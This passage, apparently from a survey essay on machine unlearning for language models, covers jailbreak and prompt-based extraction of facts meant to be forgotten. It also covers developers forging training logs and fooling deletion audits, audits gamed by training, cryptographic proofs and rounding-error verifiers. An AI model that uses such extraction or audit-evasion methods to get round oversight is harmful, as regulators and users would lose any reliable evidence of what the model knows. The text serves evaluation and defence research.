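Much of this would matter less if users could only send prompts to a hosted service, because they could not compress the weights, retrain them or examine the probabilities of answers that the provider withholds. Li and colleagues proposed unlearning for this setting. A jailbreak might still bring out knowledge that the model merely hides, but hiding it could be nearly as good as removing it, since the harm comes from what the service outputs. The report in 凤凰网 compares blocking dangerous answers to putting a gate on a warehouse that still has the goods inside, but grants that blocking them has value.

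The reply is right about what to measure. For a hosted model, a large extraction test resembles the actual threat, and its limited statistical bound is more informative when the pool of prompts resembles what users send.

The suppression does have to hold up against prompting, and the evidence that it can is mixed. Gupta and colleagues drew out the facts with prompts alone. The methods that Ye and colleagues tested often failed even against what they call a "very weak" attacker, who asks ordinary questions in various formats and has no access to the parameters. Both studies used facts about people. For hazardous knowledge, Li and colleagues ran an automatic search for jailbreaks against RMU and found none, but the search covered only one question from each subject.

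A user can also keep trying. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of working, a hundred attempts will succeed at least once 63% of the time. A provider can close the account of someone who keeps trying, but that protection comes from hosting the model and would help a model trained only to refuse in much the same way. The reply also depends on users being unable to change the weights, which is no longer true if the provider lets customers fine-tune the hosted model, even if they can't see the weights.

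## What an outside party can verify

A certificate is a theorem about a procedure, but a regulator or independent evaluator sees only a file of weights or a hosted model. To convince them, a developer might have to prove three claims, each of which needs its own evidence: that it ran the stated procedure, that the released model meets the procedure's bound, and that the model lacks the hazardous knowledge.

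### Why the weights cannot prove deletion

*On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) showed that an outside party cannot tell from a model's weights whether it has unlearned a given record, because training can reach the same weights with or without that record. An ordinary training step depends only on the average gradient over a batch of records. If two records have gradients of 0.9 and 0.1, the average is 0.5, and two other records with gradients of 0.4 and 0.6 would produce the same step.

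A training log does not settle the matter either. Suppose the developer saves the weights wₜ and the batch xₜ at every step, and a verifier repeats each step. Rounding differs slightly between machines, so the verifier has to allow a small error τ. The log passes if

‖wₜ₊₁ − g(wₜ, xₜ)‖ ≤ τ at every step,

where g(w, x) is the result of one training step from weights w on batch x. A dishonest developer can keep all the weights and replace each batch that contained the record with a substitute that gives nearly the same step. The new log passes, although the developer never retrained. Thudi and colleagues call this *forging*.

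The forging experiment used a small image network trained on MNIST. Each replacement for a batch was the best match among random batches drawn from the other images. With batches of 1,000 images, the substitute steps missed the recorded weights by a distance of only about 0.000001. The error stayed below 0.0001 even when every substitute came from a pool of 1,000 images, a sixtieth of the data. Larger batches made forging easier because averages over many records resemble one another. The experiment did not test language models.

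Thudi and colleagues concluded that a developer can make an auditable claim only about the process that produced a model. They are right that, in practice, someone still has to check that the developer used the certified algorithm. Their further claim that forging invalidates the definitions behind approximate unlearning goes too far for (ε, δ)-unlearning, which compares probability distributions over many runs rather than single sets of weights. They argue that a developer could choose batches so that even the distributions match, but a certificate's reference procedure specifies how the batches are drawn.

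If no batch contained the record to be deleted, Ullah and colleagues' batch algorithm correctly returns the old model unchanged. A developer who ignores the deletion request returns the same file, so an outside party could distinguish the two cases only by the log, which the developer may have forged.

*The Measure of Deception* (2025) proves that the set of data that could forge a given step shrinks quickly as the tolerance τ gets smaller. Abdullah X's bit-for-bit replay suggests that a verifier with the same hardware and software might even be able to set τ to zero. That verifier would also need the training data and enough computing power to repeat the run.

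Checks on a model's answers are easier to fool. *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning* (Zhou, Zhu and Liu, 2026) presents an attack that changes only the model's responses and deceived such checks about 97% of the time. Another kind of check has users plant marked examples in the training data, request their deletion and see whether the model still reacts to the mark. *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo, 2026) cites 2024 work by Binchi Zhang and colleagues showing that a dishonest provider can fool these checks too.

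### Cryptographic proofs that the procedure ran

Cryptography can prove that a computation took place without the verifier having to repeat it. Eisenhofer, Riepel and colleagues (2022), in *Verifiable and Provably Secure Machine Unlearning*, built a protocol for unlearning on this idea. The developer publishes hashes, which are short fingerprints, of the model, the training data and a list of deleted records. Changing any of these later would change its fingerprint. The developer then supplies three proofs:

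- A proof of training shows that the agreed algorithm produced the model from the fingerprinted data.
- A proof of unlearning shows that the agreed unlearning algorithm produced the new model and that the requested records moved to the deleted list.
- A proof of non-membership shows a user that their record is on the deleted list and therefore not in the training data.

The deleted list can only grow, and each later proof of training shows that no record newly added to the training data is on it. The developer therefore cannot secretly restore a deleted record. Eisenhofer and colleagues proved this under standard cryptographic assumptions, including that nobody can find two inputs with the same fingerprint.

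The proofs take far more computation than the training they describe. Eisenhofer and colleagues trained a linear regression on 100 records with ten features each, passing over the data three times. The proof of training took four and a half minutes on a server with 256 gigabytes of memory. They then deleted ten records by three methods:

| Unlearning method | Time to make the proof | Time to check it |
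|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 4 min 58 s | 1 min 48 s |
| Subtracting the record's saved updates | 2 min 18 s | 49 s |
| Gradient ascent | 53 s | 20 s |

The largest model in the comparison was a small neural network, whose proof of training took 24 minutes. Gradient ascent was the quickest method to prove, but it has no certificate of unlearning, so a valid proof would show only that the developer had run it.

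*ZK-APEX* (Maheri, Cotterill and colleagues, 2025) handles a larger model by avoiding the need to prove any training. Its method sets selected weights to zero and adjusts others by a fixed formula, which is much easier to prove than thousands of training steps. For a vision transformer, generating the proof took about two hours and less than 0.7 gigabytes of memory, and the proof file was about 400 megabytes. The unlearning method also recovered about 70% of the original accuracy on a language model with 125 million parameters, but the two-hour figure is for the vision model. The method is approximate, and the proof establishes only that someone followed the formula.

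In one setting, the owner of a phone uses a *zero-knowledge* proof to show the model's provider that the phone has carried out a deletion, without revealing the personalised weights on it. A developer of a large model would have to prove something similar to outsiders. This kind of proof would suit hazardous material because the developer could keep both the weights and the forget set secret, but outsiders would then have to trust someone else's judgement that the forget set contained the right documents.

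Forging can also get around a cryptographic proof. Thudi and colleagues pointed out that a developer could find substitute batches and then actually train on them, making the proof of computation valid. They thought verifiable computation was promising but would also need rules about where the data came from. *zkUnlearner* (2025) offers defences against two known forging methods. Fixing the random order of the batches before training would also remove much of the developer's freedom to choose convenient ones.

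For hazardous knowledge, copies are a bigger problem than forging. Eisenhofer and colleagues' protocol gives every record a unique identifier, and they acknowledge that a developer could add a deleted record again under another identifier. With web text this can happen by accident, because the same paper may appear on several sites. The proof of non-membership would then be valid for one copy even though the model had trained on another. The protocol also has to start from an agreed initial model. If that model came from another organisation, the proofs would not cover anything it had already learned.

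### Testing the procedure's bound

Even if an outsider accepts that the developer ran the procedure, the procedure may not have the stated ε, perhaps because of a mistake in the proof or the software. Sarmasarkar and colleagues designed an audit that can show the stated ε is wrong but, like any test, cannot prove it is correct.

The auditor sets aside some groups of records and trains the model many times. In each run, a random half of the groups are included in the training data and then unlearned, while the other half are left out. The auditor then guesses from the unlearned model which groups were in the training data. If unlearning worked perfectly, the guesses would be no better than chance.

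With ten groups, there are 252 ways to choose five, so a blind guess is right 0.4% of the time. Under an (ε, 0) certificate, each possible unlearned model is within a factor e^ε of the same reference, so any two choices are within e^(2ε) of each other. The chance of naming the right five is then at most

e^(2ε) / (e^(2ε) + 251).

For ε = 1 this is 2.9%. An auditor who is right half the time has shown that ε is at least about 2.8.

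Sarmasarkar and colleagues audited unlearning methods on CIFAR-100 images and text by Shakespeare. For two methods with proofs, they found only very small lower bounds on ε, consistent with the claimed guarantees. Two of the three auditors had helped develop one of these methods, the model-clipping method from *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks*. For methods without proofs, including gradient ascent and fine-tuning on the retain set, the lower bounds often exceeded 50 or 60. At ε = 50, a certificate would allow almost any difference between the two models.

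An outsider could hardly run this audit on a large language model, because it requires repeated training and unlearning. It also evaluates the procedure as a whole, so its results are not specific to the file the developer released.

### Rounding errors in the released file

A developer can follow a certified procedure faithfully and still release a model that violates its bound, because the proofs assume exact arithmetic and computers round. Suppose a program stores the sum of 1,000 numbers to three significant digits, so a true sum of 512.7 is stored as 513. When the program deletes a number equal to 0.113, it gets 512.887 and rounds this back to 513. After a hundred such deletions, the true sum is 501.4, but the program still stores 513. Even if it then divides by the remaining 900 numbers exactly, it gets a mean of 0.570 instead of 0.557.

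Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Mathematical to Executable Certificates for Machine Unlearning*, found the same failure in experiments that replayed streams of deletion requests, and built a check for it. They worked mainly with ridge regression, where the retrained weights θ\* are the exact solution of Hθ\* = B. The matrix H and the vector B are sums over the retained records, and each deletion subtracts one record's contribution. The program's stored H and B drift from their true values as rounding errors build up. A check that uses the stored values can therefore give an error of zero for weights that are far from θ\*.

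Their verifier therefore keeps an upper limit on the drift and rounds that limit upwards at every step. It also keeps an approximate inverse P of the matrix H. Let θ be the weights in the file. If

‖I − PH‖ ≤ a < 1 and ‖P(B − Hθ)‖ ≤ r,

then ‖θ − θ\*‖ ≤ r / (1 − a).

The expression B − Hθ measures how far the released weights are from satisfying the equation that the retrained weights satisfy, and P converts that error into a distance. Dividing by 1 − a accounts for P being only an approximate inverse. With a = 0.1 and r = 0.0009, the verifier can establish without retraining that the released weights are within 0.001 of the retrained ones. If the developer then adds Gaussian noise of a suitable size, the distance also gives the kind of guarantee that Pandey and colleagues defined.

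Zhao and colleagues ran a stress test with 9,000 outputs from a simulated service that stored its sums as 32-bit numbers. The check against the stored equation passed 1,703 outputs outside the 0.1% tolerance. The new check passed none of them, but at first it approved only 4,838 of the 7,293 outputs that were good enough. When the service used 64-bit numbers, all 9,000 outputs were within the tolerance and the new check approved them all.

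The number format of the final file can also make a bound impossible to meet. In one experiment, no file in BF16, a 16-bit format common in language models, could have met the tolerance, though a file in FP16, another 16-bit format, could have.

The check also changed the outcome for published methods. With Guo and colleagues' Newton step, rounding forced the developer to retrain up to four deletion requests earlier than the original software indicated. A method for graph data produced weights with a median error of 8.9%, far above the 0.1% tolerance Zhao and colleagues had set in advance.

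The largest test used Llama 3.2, a language model with three billion parameters, to judge whether answers were safe. The model itself stayed frozen, so it kept whatever it had learned in pre-training. The deletions affected only a final layer of 3,073 weights. This layer passed the best version of the check at all 21 points where Zhao and colleagues applied it, typically in about a second. This version needs a matrix with one entry for every pair of weights, which means about nine million entries for the final layer but about nine billion billion for the whole model.

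The verifier in Zhao and colleagues' work belongs to the developer, who already trusts the computation. They present it as a complement to cryptographic proofs, because a proof that an update ran does not show how much rounding error accumulated. They also state that closeness to a retrained model "does not establish semantic forgetting".

### Evidence from the provider's own audit

For full-sized language models, some researchers have looked for evidence that is easier to produce. Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026), in *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, argue that someone who requests deletion is owed evidence of it. Their audit compares the model before and after unlearning. For each answer, it calculates

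G = average over the answer's tokens of (log p_old − log p_new),

where p_old and p_new are the probabilities that the two models give to each token. If the old model gave every token a probability of 0.5 and the new one gives 0.05, G is about 2.3. The audit score is the chance that a randomly chosen forgotten answer has a larger G than a randomly chosen retained one. A score of 1 means that the two groups separate perfectly, and 0.5 means that they do not separate at all.

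Tiwary and colleagues tested eleven unlearning methods on TOFU's invented authors and on MUSE, a benchmark of news articles and books. They scored each method on the audit, on forgetting, on preserving other abilities, and on whether an attacker could tell from the responses which data someone had asked to delete. No method did well on all four measures, but many did very well on the audit. When an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 had to forget a tenth of the TOFU authors, NPO and SimNPO scored 1.000 on the audit and RMU scored 0.999, while gradient ascent scored only 0.623.

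These scores are evidence that the model changed, and changed more on the requested data than elsewhere, but not that it lost the information. Gupta and colleagues, who also used TOFU, found that about three-quarters of the responses they drew from NPO and SimNPO models leaked facts the models were supposed to have forgotten. The audit can also fail a correct deletion. When Ullah and colleagues' algorithm properly leaves a model unchanged, G is zero for every answer and the score is 0.5.

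Tiwary and colleagues also show that further training can produce a good score. They train the unlearned model to push G above 6 on the forget set, which makes each token about 400 times less likely on average, while holding G near zero on the retained data. The score for gradient ascent then rises to 1.000. They see this as a way to build in evidence of deletion, but an audit is much less informative when the developer has trained the model to pass it, especially if the developer also runs the audit. An outsider without both models cannot recompute the score.

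The extra training makes the change easier for an attacker to notice, so Tiwary and colleagues hide it with a second step. In the deployed system, the original model writes the answers. The system calculates G for each draft, rejects the draft if G is too high, and has the original model generate a new one without the words that caused the rejection. The unlearned model serves only as a detector, so the system still contains all the information that the unlearned model forgot, behind a filter.

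That may suit a hosted service handling privacy requests. For hazardous knowledge, it only suppresses the information, and the suppression would fail once the weights were released. Tiwary and colleagues themselves warn that anyone with the weights of either model could in theory use the engineered gap to extract the deleted data, and that applying the method to open-weight models would carry severe privacy risks.

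### Evidence about the knowledge itself

None of this evidence shows what the model knows. Much of the research was motivated by laws, such as the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, that let people demand the deletion of their own data. A regulator enforcing such a law needs to know whether a record has been removed, which a cryptographic proof could in principle show. Thudi and colleagues suggest that a regulator could check on users' behalf, since few users could afford to verify a training run. A regulator concerned with weapons knowledge would need to know whether the model still has that knowledge.

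*LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* ranks unlearning by depth, from suppressing an answer, to weakening the model's internal representation of it, to true forgetting. It says that suppression is enough to stop a model from reproducing copyrighted text under standard conditions, but that hazardous knowledge requires true forgetting. It also finds that benchmarks such as WMDP, TOFU and MUSE measure suppression well but cannot certify removal against someone who tries to recover the knowledge.

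However, it defines true forgetting as equivalence to a model retrained without the forget set. An evaluator who accepted proof of that equivalence would still need separate evidence that the retrained model lacks the hazardous knowledge.

An evaluator's access determines what they can test directly. The survey notes that most published evaluations assume an attacker who can only send prompts, which understates the threat to many deployed models. An outside evaluator of an open-weight model can do everything an attacker can, including running relearning tests and inspecting the activations, but an evaluator of a hosted model can do only what the developer permits. If the developer permits only prompts, the evaluator cannot distinguish a model that has lost the knowledge from an unchanged model behind a good filter.
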